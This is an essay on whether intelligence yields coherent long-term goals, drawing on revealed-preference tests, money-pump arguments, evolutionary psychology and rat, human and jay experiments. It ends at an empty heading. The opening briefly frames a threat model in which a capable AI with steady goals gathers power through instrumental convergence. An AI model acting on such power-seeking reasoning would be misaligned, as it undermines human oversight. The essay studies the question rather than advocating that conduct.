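# Humans and animals as evidence on whether intelligence brings coherent goals

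## The question and how coherence can be measured

Some arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe assume that highly intelligent minds of any kind will pursue large goals consistently over long periods. This assumption matters because resources, better technology and a system's own survival help with almost any ambitious goal, a pattern that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named instrumental convergence. A capable system with one large, steady goal therefore has a reason to gather power whether or not people want it to. That reason is much weaker if the system's goals are small, conflict with each other, or change from week to week.

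Humans and other animals are the only minds that arose without human design, and both sides of the dispute appeal to them. People earn and save money long before they know what they will spend it on, train for years to enter a profession, and together have transformed the planet. But they also contradict themselves daily, and the transformation of the planet is ambiguous evidence of coherent goals. The AI researcher Richard Ngo points out that nobody had to plan over centuries to bring it about. Many individuals each extended their own influence a little, with a slightly better tool or a slightly longer journey. Evolution also gave people a drive toward power itself, so it is hard to tell how much of their ambition comes from reasoning that power would help them achieve other goals.

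### Intelligence, goal-directedness and coherence

Intelligence is the general ability to learn, reason and solve new problems, which IQ tests estimate in people. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system selects its actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. Coherence is the degree to which a system's choices fit one stable set of goals. These definitions do not imply that the three increase together. Ngo gives the example of the human visual system, which does a great deal of useful cognition but is not very goal-directed in itself.

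Goals also differ from desires and habits. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a goal as a mental state that steers behaviour toward actions likely to achieve it. A desire may never affect what a person does, and a habit may not be rational. Goals also combine with new knowledge. For example, someone whose goal is to avoid injury, and who learns that regular stretching prevents it, will start to stretch.

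Ngo breaks agency down into six abilities, each of them a matter of degree:

- self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world
- planning: it considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones
- consequentialism: it chooses among them by the value of their outcomes
- scale: its choices respond to effects that are far away or far in the future
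- coherence: it is internally unified behind the single plan it judges best
- flexibility: it adapts the plan when circumstances change

He offers the list only as a starting point. His fifth item is about whether the parts inside the system work together, while the definition of coherence above is about choices, which an experimenter can observe.

A mind can have a lot of some of these traits and little of others. Abel and Ho use the example of a person who sets out to run the Boston marathon. Suppose she plans her training months ahead, chooses the schedule because of where it leads, and rearranges it when her knee starts to hurt, but stays in bed on cold mornings. She is a good planner, a consequentialist and flexible, but her coherence is poor. A rat that has learned, in a few sessions, to run through a maze for water has a different mix. If experimenters move the water and the rat stops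 going to the old place, they take this as evidence that a goal, not a habit, was guiding it. So the rat acts for an outcome and adjusts when the outcome moves. While it is thirsty, its goals may well conflict less than the runner's, but nothing in its behaviour suggests a plan that reaches beyond the maze. A single score for "agency" would hide these differences.

### Why a utility function alone explains nothing

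Economists describe a consistent chooser with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every option, such that the chooser always takes the available option with the highest number. Every creature acts as though it maximizes some utility function, so defining coherence this way would make every creature coherent.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah pressed this objection, and Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, restates it with a creature that only twitches on the ground. For every possible history of the world up to a given moment, a utility function can assign 1 to the twitch the creature actually makes next and 0 to every other movement it could have made. The creature maximizes this function perfectly, and the same construction works for a philosopher, a falling leaf or a broken robot. Since we have to see the behaviour before we can write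 the function down, the function doesn't rule out any behaviour.

Any behaviour can look coherent if the observer is free to decide what counts as an option. Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly back. If the only options are "in Paris" and "at home", the traveller has paid two fares to end up where they started. If "a week in Paris and then home" is an option, the traveller wasted nothing. A test of coherence therefore has to fix the options before observing the choices. It also needs some minimal assumption about what the chooser wants, such as that more food is better than less. Without that assumption, any behaviour could be explained by saying that the chooser is indifferent to everything. The experimenter can still choose the wrong options, and an animal that seems to contradict itself may care about something the experimenter left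 out.

Measures of goal-directedness have the same problem. One common approach scores a mouse in a maze by how well the hypothesis "it is trying to reach the cheese" predicts its turns. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether the mouse wants this cheese or any cheese, now or later, and whether hunger is the real goal. They also consider a maze with no cheese, where all routes are equally good and the measure can't distinguish a random walk from a determined search unless it has a special rule for unreachable goals. This second problem matters for intelligence because a mouse that fails to reach the cheese may not want it or may be unable to get it, and a test that confuses the two will make clever animals look purposeful by default. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no objective measure of goal-directedness exists, only a measure of how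 well a particular model fits a particular system. This is a less serious problem for comparisons in which every subject faces the same options under the same model.

Grace replies to Shah that a creature's actual preferences matter as well as its behaviour. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars, one enjoying the view and the other stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look identical from outside, but the second couple will probably settle their disagreement and drive off. Similarly, a creature whose preferences conflict may come under pressure to change, even if an observer could invent a utility function that fits everything it has done so far.

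This seems right, but it requires some way to find out what the inner preferences are. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then used a second program to try to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The program did no better than chance. The result is narrow, since the networks were tiny and raw weights are hard to interpret, but it helps explain why most of the evidence on coherence comes from choices.

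### Three things an experimenter can measure

Consistent choice means that a single ranking of the options could explain every choice. Constancy over time means still preferring the planned option when the time comes to choose. Persistence means continuing toward a goal despite delay, distraction and obstacles.

To test for consistent choice, the experimenter offers many overlapping sets of options and looks for contradictions among the answers. To test for constancy, the experimenter offers the same choice at least twice, once well in advance and once when the reward is near. Testing persistence requires a task dull or difficult enough for people to give up on, and a record of when they do.

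A good result on one of these measures is little evidence of a good result on the others. A shopper might rank fruit above bread on Monday and bread above fruit on Tuesday, and follow each day's ranking without exception. Her choices are perfectly consistent within each day, but she shows no constancy from one day to the next. Another person may have held the same ambition for twenty years, and confirmed it whenever asked, without ever acting on it.

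### Contradictions in a shopping basket

The most developed test of consistent choice comes from consumer economics. Suppose a shop sells apples and loaves of bread, and the same buyer visits twice, at different prices. We write each basket as (apples, loaves).

| Price of an apple, of a loaf | Basket bought | Cost | Basket left behind | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | (2, 4) | 10 | (4, 2) | 8 |
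| 2, 1 | (4, 2) | 10 | (2, 4) | 8 |

On the first visit the buyer spent 10, but she could have bought (4, 2) and had 2 left over. She could even have bought slightly more of both goods than (4, 2) contains, such as 4.5 apples and 2.5 loaves for 9.5. She chose (2, 4) instead, so she liked it at least as much as that larger bundle. If more is better, she must rank (2, 4) strictly above (4, 2). By the same reasoning, the second visit shows that she ranks (4, 2) strictly above (2, 4). No utility function u can satisfy both u(2, 4) > u(4, 2) and u(4, 2) > u(2, 4), so no single ranking explains the two purchases. Harbaugh and colleagues use the same step in *GARP for Kids*. If someone picks one bundle over a second, and the second contains more than a third, they have ranked the first above the third, even if the third was never on offer.

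On each visit, the buyer bought more of whichever good was more expensive. Perhaps she likes to be seen with expensive groceries. In that case the price is part of what she is choosing, so (2, 4) on the first visit is a different option from (2, 4) on the second, and the contradiction disappears. The test shows that she is inconsistent only if the same basket counts as the same option whatever the prices.

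The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends the reasoning to any number of purchases. If the buyer could have afforded another basket, the one she bought counts as at least as good. If the other basket cost strictly less, the one she bought counts as better. GARP forbids any chain of these comparisons that returns to its starting basket and includes at least one "better". The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function can explain them all. GARP does not restrict which goods a buyer prefers, so someone who buys only bread can pass.

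Since a single inconsistency is enough to fail the test, researchers usually report how bad the failure is. Afriat's efficiency index measures this by multiplying what the buyer spent on each visit by a number e between 0 and 1. Another basket then counts as affordable only if it cost no more than this reduced budget. The index is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear. In this example, at e = 0.9, the reduced budget is 9. The basket the buyer passed over cost 8, so it still counts as affordable and the contradiction remains. At e = 0.8, the reduced budget is 8, exactly what the other basket cost. Each basket then counts as at least as good as the other, which is a tie and therefore consistent. Any e above 0.8 brings the contradiction back, so the index is 0.8.

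The usual reading is that such a buyer wastes up to a fifth of her money, and in this example she does waste a fifth. She paid 20 in total for (2, 4) on one visit and (4, 2) on the other. If she had bought each basket on the other visit, she would have the same groceries for 16.

The reading does not generalize well. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, calls it questionable and shows that of two people, the one with less stable preferences can get the better score. Murphy and Banerjee (2025), in *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index*, point out that the index can equal 1, the mark of a perfectly rational chooser, even when the choices violate the axioms. For example, if both goods had cost 1 on the first visit, (2, 4) and (4, 2) would both have cost 6. Suppose the buyer takes (2, 4) on that visit and behaves as before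 on the second. Her choices violate GARP, because the second still reveals a strict preference for (4, 2). But even the smallest cut to the first budget puts (4, 2) out of reach on that visit and removes the violation, so the index is 1.

A buyer can also pass the test without being consistent. If one budget is larger than the other at the same prices, purchases that use up the two budgets can't contradict each other, so even someone who chooses at random will look rational. A high score is meaningful only if the budgets cross often enough to give the buyer a chance to fail. For these reasons, the index is adequate for distinguishing a nearly consistent group from a chaotic one, but rather poor for ranking individuals whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

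### The money pump

The standard reason for anyone, or any process that shapes minds, to care about contradictions is that they lead to losses. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* describes an academic in 1955 who holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She would prefer an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more. She would prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because it carries more prestige for slightly less pay. She would prefer the original full professorship to the associate position for the same reason. The dean lets her make each trade for a $20 bribe. After three trades she has her original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

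The argument in this form is weak, as Gustafsson admits, because an academic who foresees the whole sequence of trades can stop it. She knows that if she accepts the associate contract, she will then pay to swap it for the full professorship she started with. She prefers keeping the assistant professorship to that outcome, so she makes the first trade and refuses the second.

But foresight doesn't protect her if the dean rearranges the offers. He could start by asking for a small payment to leave her with the full professorship and make no further offers. If she declines, he will offer the associate contract, and if she declines that too, the assistant one. Reasoning backward, she sees that at the last step she would take the assistant contract over the full professorship. She prefers the associate contract to the assistant one, so she would take it at the middle step. Refusing to pay now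 therefore means ending up as an associate professor, and she prefers the full professorship even at a small cost. So she pays, although she could have kept the full professorship for free by declining all three offers.

The argument does show that cyclic preferences can lead a clear-headed agent into a sure loss in some possible situation, but only under certain assumptions. One is that past offers do not change what it is rational to choose now. Another is that "a full professorship" is the same outcome, apart from the money, as "a full professorship that I paid for when I could have had it free". Without the second assumption, the twitching creature's defence is available again, which is why Gustafsson adopts a rule that treats outcomes as different only where a rational agent could care about the difference.

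The money-pump argument does not show that real creatures meet anyone who would exploit their cyclic preferences, or that intelligence removes cycles. An agent without cycles may also have only modest goals, such as getting a cup of coffee. Philosophers dispute how far the argument extends beyond cycles. Gustafsson defends money pumps for most of the axioms behind expected utility theory, on which a rational agent weighs the utility of each outcome by its probability. For one axiom, continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reviews the theorems usually cited and finds none stating that an agent must maximize expected utility or else be liable to choose strategies that are worse by its own lights. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent fits the theory if and only if its preferences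 satisfy four axioms, but not that the agent has a reason to satisfy them.

The strength of the pressure towards coherence is unknown. Grace lists three ways it could act: a creature may notice its own conflicts and repair them, the process that produces creatures may favour the less wasteful ones, or coherent creatures may outcompete the rest. She concedes that it has not made humans coherent after hundreds of thousands of years. Her example is the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which people's answers persistently fit no expected utility function. She is cautious about what to infer from this, because other forces may have worked against coherence. For example, a little hypocrisy can benefit a social animal.

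## Why evolved drives are not the goal of reproduction

Natural selection shaped the goals of humans and animals by a single criterion, as gene variants that led to more reproduction became more common. But humans and animals do not all pursue reproduction as their one overriding goal, because selection works through drives that led to reproduction in the past and may no longer do so.

### How selection builds a drive

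Some of our distant ancestors carried gene variants that made sweet food slightly more pleasant. Energy was scarce and ripe fruit was a good source of it, so these ancestors ate a little better and left slightly more surviving children, who inherited the variants. After enough generations, nearly everyone carried them. A child today inherits taste receptors connected to the brain's machinery for pleasure and learning. The child eats a fig, enjoys it and wants more figs, without needing to know that sugar contains energy or that energy helps people raise families.

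Selection produced fear, lust and attachment to infants in the same way. It also shaped how animals learn. For example, a rat that falls ill just once can connect the illness to the taste of something it ate hours earlier.

The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides concluded in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that individual organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Fitness here means success in passing on genes, whether through one's own children or through relatives. An adaptation-executer acts on the drives and responses that selection built into its ancestors, without aiming at reproduction itself. Some of these drives and responses are directed at goals, but the goals are immediate, such as staying warm or protecting an infant. To explain why a woman salts her eggs, Tooby and Cosmides would ask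 what taste for salt she inherited, and how that taste matched the salt her ancestors needed and could find. They think it is a mistake to ask how the salt will increase her fitness.

### When the environment changes

Following an evolved drive also serves reproduction as long as the environment stays roughly the same, but it can stop doing so when the environment changes. Sugar and fat are now cheap in rich countries, but people's tastes haven't adjusted, so many people eat enough of them to damage their health.

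Experimenters can also deliberately separate a drive from its reproductive benefit. A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and the parent regurgitates food. In experiments Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck published in 1950, chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands near its tip than at a realistic model of a gull's head. The rod looks nothing like a parent and provides no food, but it exaggerates the features that trigger pecking. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus.

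Contraception is the most important human case. Sex used to lead to children often enough that selection could work through sexual desire, with no need for a separate desire for the largest possible family. Contraception breaks this link, and many people now have sex without having most of the children it would once have produced. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, the anthropologist Donald Symons (1990) stresses that most people in industrial societies knowingly choose to have many fewer children than they could. They know they could have more because they have seen couples with ordinary incomes raise very large families, and few of them want to do the same.

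Intelligence doesn't turn evolved drives into a goal of reproducing. Inventing contraceptives and cheap sweets took a good deal of intelligence, and people used it to get what their drives reward more easily or with fewer consequences.

### Why selection did not build a general drive for fitness

Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, give three arguments that an animal that aimed directly at fitness could not have evolved, even though it would seem to have an advantage over one with fallible appetites.

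Mistakes that reduce fitness have nothing in common that an animal could learn to detect. Suppose an early human discovers that sex with relatives reduces fitness. If she generalizes and avoids all contact with relatives, she makes a new mistake, because helping them often increases fitness. But if she has a contagious disease, she should keep away from them. What counts as a mistake depends on whether the problem is mating, helping or disease.

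Most effects on fitness can't be seen within one lifetime. Cosmides and Tooby (1987), in *From Evolution to Behavior*, imagine someone deciding between fruit and faeces by asking which will lead to more grandchildren. The person would have to wait two generations for the answer, and even then couldn't know how many grandchildren the other diet would have produced. Watching other people would help little, since their lives differ in many other ways.

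The person cannot rely on advice either, as the case of helping relatives shows. Selection favours helping when C < rB, where C is how much reproduction the helper loses, B is how much the relative gains, and r is their relatedness, which is one half for full siblings. Suppose that by helping her brother a woman would lose 4 units of reproduction and he would gain 6. His gain counts for only 3 towards spreading her genes, so selection favours refusing. Their mother is equally related to both, so for her the gain of 6 outweighs the loss of 4. For the brother, his sister's loss counts for only 2 against his own gain of 6. Selection has therefore shaped both mother and brother to press her to help more than is best for spreading her own genes, and neither has a reason to teach her the right rule.

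The last problem with maximizing fitness directly is that there are too many options to evaluate. When a tiger charges, a general fitness maximizer would have to estimate how many grandchildren would result from every possible action, including irrelevant ones such as singing. An inherited fear of predators narrows the options to running, fighting or hiding.

Natural selection avoids these difficulties because it requires no prediction. Millions of individuals live and die with slightly different drives, and the drives that lead to the most descendants become common.

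This argument seems convincing about our ancestors, but Tooby and Cosmides go too far when they say that a goal such as "maximize your fitness" is probably impossible to build into any computational system. A modern person who has read some biology knows things that no early human knew, and could use that knowledge to adopt roughly that goal. They would get a long way by having many children and looking after them.

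The argument also doesn't show that the mind consists mainly of specialized mechanisms, each for its own problem. Cosmides and Tooby themselves allow for general reasoning, provided that specialized mechanisms surround it. Their best-known evidence for specialization comes from a card puzzle in which people check whether a rule has been broken. People do badly with an abstract rule but much better with "if you drink alcohol, you must be over eighteen". Cosmides attributed the improvement to an evolved ability to detect cheats, people who take a benefit without paying its cost. Other psychologists attributed it to general rules about permission that people learn from experience. According to Lloyd (1999), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, the experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, and Cosmides relied on claims about evolution to choose between them. Lloyd also denies that evolutionary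 biology supports only the specialized view. This dispute is about how much of human thought is learned, and people could be adaptation executors on either account.

### The case for treating organisms as maximizers

Behavioural ecologists often assume that animals maximize fitness, or something close to it such as food per minute. This assumption yields precise predictions. Suppose a bird finds 10 berries in its first minute at a bush, 6 in the second, 3 in the third and 1 in the fourth, and the flight to the next bush takes 2 minutes. Leaving after one minute gives it 10 berries every 3 minutes, or 3.3 per minute. Leaving after two minutes gives 4.0 per minute, and leaving after three gives 3.8, so it should leave after two. If the flight takes 6 minutes, leaving after one, two, three or four minutes gives 1.4, 2.0, 2.1 or 2.0 berries per minute, so it should stay for three. Eric Charnov's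 marginal value theorem of 1976 generalizes this calculation. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) accept that foraging animals approximately follow the theorem, and that assuming maximization can be useful for building models.

They deny that it explains the behaviour. The bird could do nearly as well with a simple inherited rule, such as leaving when berries come more slowly than usual for the area. The bird's having that rule still needs explaining, and the explanation lies in past environments.

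Some researchers apply the same approach to people. Robin Dunbar proposed in 1988 that the great variety of social arrangements could come from a single rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", applied in different circumstances. In the same year, John and Stamati Crook reported that in certain conditions Tibetans who shared a wife did better reproductively than they would have in other marriages. Symons objects that the conditions included landlords, taxes and inherited estates, which are far too recent for selection to have adapted people to them. This is a good objection to calling the marriage system an adaptation, but it is weaker against the observation that people in an unfamiliar situation found an arrangement that helped them reproduce. Symons also reports Tooby's concession that people since the invention of farming can't have been behaving too badly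 in evolutionary terms, because there are so many more of them than before.

Another objection is that an organism could maximize its expected fitness by executing its adaptations, just as a chess program tries to win by executing instructions. The goal would explain why the organism behaves as it does, and the adaptations would explain how. An animal that fails in a strange environment may still have been pursuing that goal and only had the wrong expectations, as a chess program that loses was still trying to win.

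This view has some merit. Chess programs score positions by features that tend to go with winning, such as having more pieces, and pleasure in sweetness is arguably a similar score. But the programmer designed those scores to help the program win, and the program can look ahead to checkmate and give up any number of pieces to reach it. Animals have nothing comparable that checks their pleasures against how many descendants they are likely to have. Symons uses chess to make the opposite point, that a mind whose only rule was to maximize offspring would be like a chess program whose only rule was "win".

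The appeal to wrong expectations also needs a limit. If an observer can attribute any expectations that fit the behaviour, every creature maximizes expected fitness, just as every creature, even one that only twitches, maximizes some utility function. And wrong expectations do not explain contraception, because people who take the pill correctly expect to have fewer children.

### What evidence would separate the views

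Counting the offspring of people who behave in different ways is a poor test. In Symons's example, even if fever evolved to fight infection, the people with the highest fevers may have fewer children than average because they were the sickest to begin with. Also, in a familiar environment, a good set of drives and a true desire for fitness lead to much the same behaviour.

The informative cases are those where a drive leads to different behavior than pursuing fitness would. *Adaptation executors*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of taste. If taste served fitness directly, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant, but their tastes mostly stay the same.

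Tooby and Cosmides discuss Israeli kibbutzim, collective settlements where unrelated boys and girls grew up together in small groups from infancy. As adults, they showed little sexual interest in each other, although they were suitable partners. The proposed explanation is that people lose sexual interest in anyone they lived closely with in early childhood. Among our ancestors, those were usually siblings, so the response prevented inbreeding. In the kibbutzim, it suppressed interest in unrelated peers, even though they knew they were unrelated. The drive-based account predicts this mistake in advance, while someone who thinks people maximize reproduction can always look for a hidden benefit, for example that strangers are easier to deceive than people who have known you since infancy.

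Small families are a harder case, because two well-educated children could conceivably leave more descendants than six poor ones. Researchers would have to follow families for several generations to test this. If small families turned out to leave more great-grandchildren, the maximizing view would become much more plausible. Its defenders would still have to explain why some people choose to have no children and don't make up for it by helping their relatives have more.

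### How people come to want money, mathematics and fame

Even if people only execute inherited adaptations, they can want many things their ancestors never encountered, partly because inherited mechanisms respond to present conditions. Symons lists some of the drives that seem to shape human social life, including sensual pleasure, self-esteem and status, along with the ability to imagine alternative futures and plan for them. He offers the list as a literary description, not a tested theory, but it suggests how fixed drives and learning could combine to produce new wants.

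Money is the simplest example. A coin isn't rewarding in itself, but a child learns that it buys sweets, and later comfort, safety and other people's respect. After enough of these experiences, the child wants money even with nothing particular to spend it on. The drive for status can produce new wants in the same way. In a small band, a person might gain respect by hunting well or settling quarrels. Someone with the same drive who grows up with television and newspapers can learn to want fame, the attention of millions of strangers.

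Evolved drives can lead to an interest in mathematics through several steps. Cosmides and Tooby list chess and college statistics among the things human minds can do but did not evolve to do. A girl might first work at arithmetic because her teacher praises her, then discover that solving a hard problem is satisfying, and then join a community that admires good proofs. By forty she may care more about one unsolved problem than about her salary. Her drives explain how she came to care about it, but nobody could have predicted from them alone which problem it would be.

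Learned wants can also organize a great deal of behaviour. The Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, encountered tobacco and cannabis only recently. Symons cites the anthropologist Robert Bailey, who found that about half of the men and a third of the women smoked. Bailey knew of Efe who had walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back the same day for a supply that would last twelve hours. Drugs are a special case, because they act directly on the brain's chemistry. But such a trip takes planning and persistence, and it has a goal that no distant ancestor could have had.

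### Having other goals is not having incoherent goals

People who do not pursue reproduction may still have coherent goals. A goal's coherence does not depend on where it came from or whether it helps anyone reproduce. The mathematician may have no children and still choose consistently, keep the same aim for decades and work toward it every day. By contrast, a bacterium can reproduce extremely well without having anything we would call a goal. Tooby and Cosmides think the confusion comes from talking about selection as though it wanted something. People who speak of evolution's purposes easily mistake them for the organism's, and any departure from them then looks like a malfunction.

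Natural selection gives some reason to expect conflict inside a mind, because it shaped different drives for different problems. Hunger, fear and lust can push an animal towards incompatible actions at the same moment. Some researchers argue that selection can even favour inconsistent choices. But an animal has only one body, so its brain has to trade the drives off, and the trade-off might be stable or might change from hour to hour.

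The Efe smokers show why the coherence of a person's goals has to be measured separately from reproductive success. Bailey found that heavy smokers gave up chances to earn large amounts of food and goods, and that men with fewer goods were less likely to obtain wives, so smoking probably reduces the number of children some men have. But a man who always prefers tobacco to food, arranges his day around getting it and has no wish to stop would have a coherent goal. A neighbour who resolves every evening to quit, then sets out for the village every morning to get tobacco, would have conflicting goals but could have the same number of children.

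## Goal-directed action and planning in animals

A hungry rat that presses a lever and gets food will press it again, but this does not show that it presses because it expects food. The food may have strengthened a tendency to press whenever the rat is near the lever, which would not require the rat to have any idea of what pressing leads to. Both explanations predict the same behaviour while the rat wants the food, so experimenters distinguish them by making the rat no longer want it.

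### The outcome devaluation test

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them another type that did not depend on pressing. The experimenters then made some rats ill after they ate the earned food, and the others ill after they ate the free food. When the rats went back to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, those that had learned to dislike the earned food pressed less than the others.

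Nausea alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill, and later tests confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing now produced something disgusting, because it produced nothing. They must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing produced this food and that this food was now bad. Abel and Ho consider this ability to combine goals with new knowledge central to having a goal.

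Rats are less flexible than this result suggests, because they often have to consume an outcome to discover its new value. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution and then became ill once. In a later test, they pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar again since the illness. In a new experiment, rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one illness, they performed the second action less but the first just as much. Tasting the sugar again reduced the first action too.

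A rat can act for an outcome, but it does not seem to work out in advance that a drink will be worth more to it when it is thirsty. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, a 2022 review, describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned one action for food pellets and another for sugar solution. When the experimenters made them thirsty instead, the rats worked harder for the solution only if they had already been given it while thirsty.

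### When an action becomes a habit

Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that rats with a lot of practice pressing a lever for food kept pressing it after the food had lost its value, even though they would have refused a pellet if offered one. Their pressing had become a habit, a response that a situation triggers even when the animal no longer wants the outcome.

Practice alone does not always produce a habit. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) says that about 360 rewarded presses can be enough when the lever works throughout a long session. But in one of his laboratory's experiments, the lever worked only during a 30-second tone, and rats still pressed for the outcome, rather than out of habit, after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewards. The rewards were randomly timed, so about half the tones passed without one. When every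 tone brought at least one reward, the rats did form a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to their behavior once its result becomes predictable.

*Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) describes another exception. Rats earned food after a certain number of presses, so faster pressing always brought more food. They remained goal-directed even after long training, and their sensitivity to the outcome appeared to grow. Habits are also reversible. According to Bouton, an unexpected reward or a new location can make an animal act for the outcome again.

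### Calculating consequences or storing values

Researchers often describe the difference between the two kinds of control using ideas from reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of learning from rewards. A model-based chooser uses a model of what each action leads to to work out which action is best now. A model-free chooser keeps only a running estimate of how good each action has been.

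Suppose a pellet is worth 1 to a rat, and pressing the lever reliably produces a pellet. After enough practice, a model-based rat and a model-free rat both value pressing at 1. An experimenter then pairs the pellets with poison in another cage, which lowers their value to −1. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* uses these values in a simulation. Back at the lever, the model-based rat stops pressing because it predicts that pressing will produce a pellet, which is now worth −1. The model-free rat still has a stored value of 1 for pressing, because nothing has happened at the lever to change it. It will press until enough unrewarded presses have lowered that value, just as it would have without the poison.

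Storing values can still be useful because calculating them takes time. If the food is always good and the lever always works, the calculation gives the same answer every time, so the rat can skip it. Relying on stored values is a disadvantage only when something changes.

### Failures to produce habits in people

If habits come from repetition, people should form them by repeating an action. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) reported creating habits this way in volunteers who pressed keys for snacks over three days. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failed attempts to do the same. Each compared shorter with longer practice, and the last two closely followed Tricomi and colleagues' procedure.

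| Participants | Task | Amount of practice | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 2 or 33 trials per signal | The experimenters disconnected one of two shock devices |
| 72 | Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | The experimenters removed one of two earphones |
| 43 | Press a key to win imaginary coins | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Instructions said that some coins now cost points |
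| 64 | Press a key for M&Ms or corn chips | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| 51 | Press a key for M&Ms or popcorn | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more |

People generally responded less for the outcome that had lost its value. In the shock experiment, for example, responses fell by 74% on the disconnected side and by 2% on the side that could still give a shock. Longer practice did not reliably weaken this adjustment in any of the experiments. The groups in the noise experiment differed somewhat, but the people with the most practice adjusted about as well as those with the least.

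People do form habits. In a field study that de Wit and colleagues describe, people who said they habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. Another study found that a new habit takes 66 days to form on average, far longer than these experiments lasted. The experimental tasks were also easy, so participants may have formed habits but overridden them. Overriding a habit may have been harder for Tricomi's volunteers, who were inside a noisy brain scanner.

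Later work has not solved the problem. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) found that repetition made people's responses feel more automatic without making them less sensitive to their outcomes. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that a different test, in which responding prevents the reward, also failed to reveal habits. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that studies can also mistake goal-directed action for habit. If the experimenters have not really made the outcome worthless, a person who keeps responding may still want it.

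A more basic limitation is that the test cannot distinguish a strong habit from a weak ability to act on goals, since either can make someone keep responding for a worthless outcome. According to de Wit and colleagues, people who rely more on model-based learning in a separate task adjust better to devaluation, but the strength of their model-free learning does not predict how well they adjust. So explaining habits as stored values is neat but has not yet worked well in people. The failures do not show that human intelligence protects people from habits, since Bouton's rats could also practise for a very long time without forming one.

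### Acting for a need that has not arisen

The devaluation test shows whether an animal acts for an outcome it wants now, but planning often requires acting for something the animal will want only later. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, named after the psychologists Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler, only humans can do this. A thirsty ape can look for water, but if the hypothesis is right, an ape that is not thirsty would never carry water on a journey to satisfy future thirst.

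Storing food is not enough to refute the hypothesis. Selection favoured ancestors that buried nuts, so a squirrel may bury them in its first autumn without knowing anything about winter. A good test therefore involves a future need that the animal has learned about, has no ready-made response to, and doesn't have when it makes its choice.

In a 2006 test of this kind, Naqshbandi and Roberts let squirrel monkeys choose between one date and four. Dates make monkeys thirsty, and the experimenters took the water away, then returned it much sooner if the monkey had chosen one date. The monkeys gradually began to choose one date more often, although they weren't thirsty when they chose. Rats in a similar experiment did not. The gradual change weakens the evidence for planning, because the monkeys may simply have learned from repeated experience that choosing four dates ended badly.

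In *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays* (2007), Raby and colleagues tested jays, which store food in the wild, without letting them learn through repeated trials where to store it. The experimenters shut each jay in one of two rooms each morning, alternating between them. One room always had breakfast and the other never did. In the evenings the jays had only ground pine nuts, which they could eat but not store. Then one evening the experimenters gave them whole nuts and the chance to store them in either room. The jays stored about three times as many in the room without breakfast.

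A jay might do this without imagining a hungry morning if it tends to store food where it has been hungry. To test this, the experimenters provided breakfast in both rooms, with peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. The jays tended to store each food in the room that did not usually have it. This makes the hunger explanation less plausible, but a bird that likes a variety of food in every place would behave the same way.

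An experiment by Correia, Dickinson and Clayton, also from 2007, challenges the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis more directly. A jay that has just eaten a lot of one food temporarily loses interest in it. The experimenters fed jays one food before letting them store food and a different one before letting them recover it. The jays learned to store the food they would want at recovery, even though they had just eaten their fill of it, which is hard to explain by present appetite. But critics of the bird studies point out that jays specialize in storing food and may have inherited special kinds of memory for it. Even if jays can plan what to store, they may not be able to plan anything else.

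### Apes and ravens that save tools

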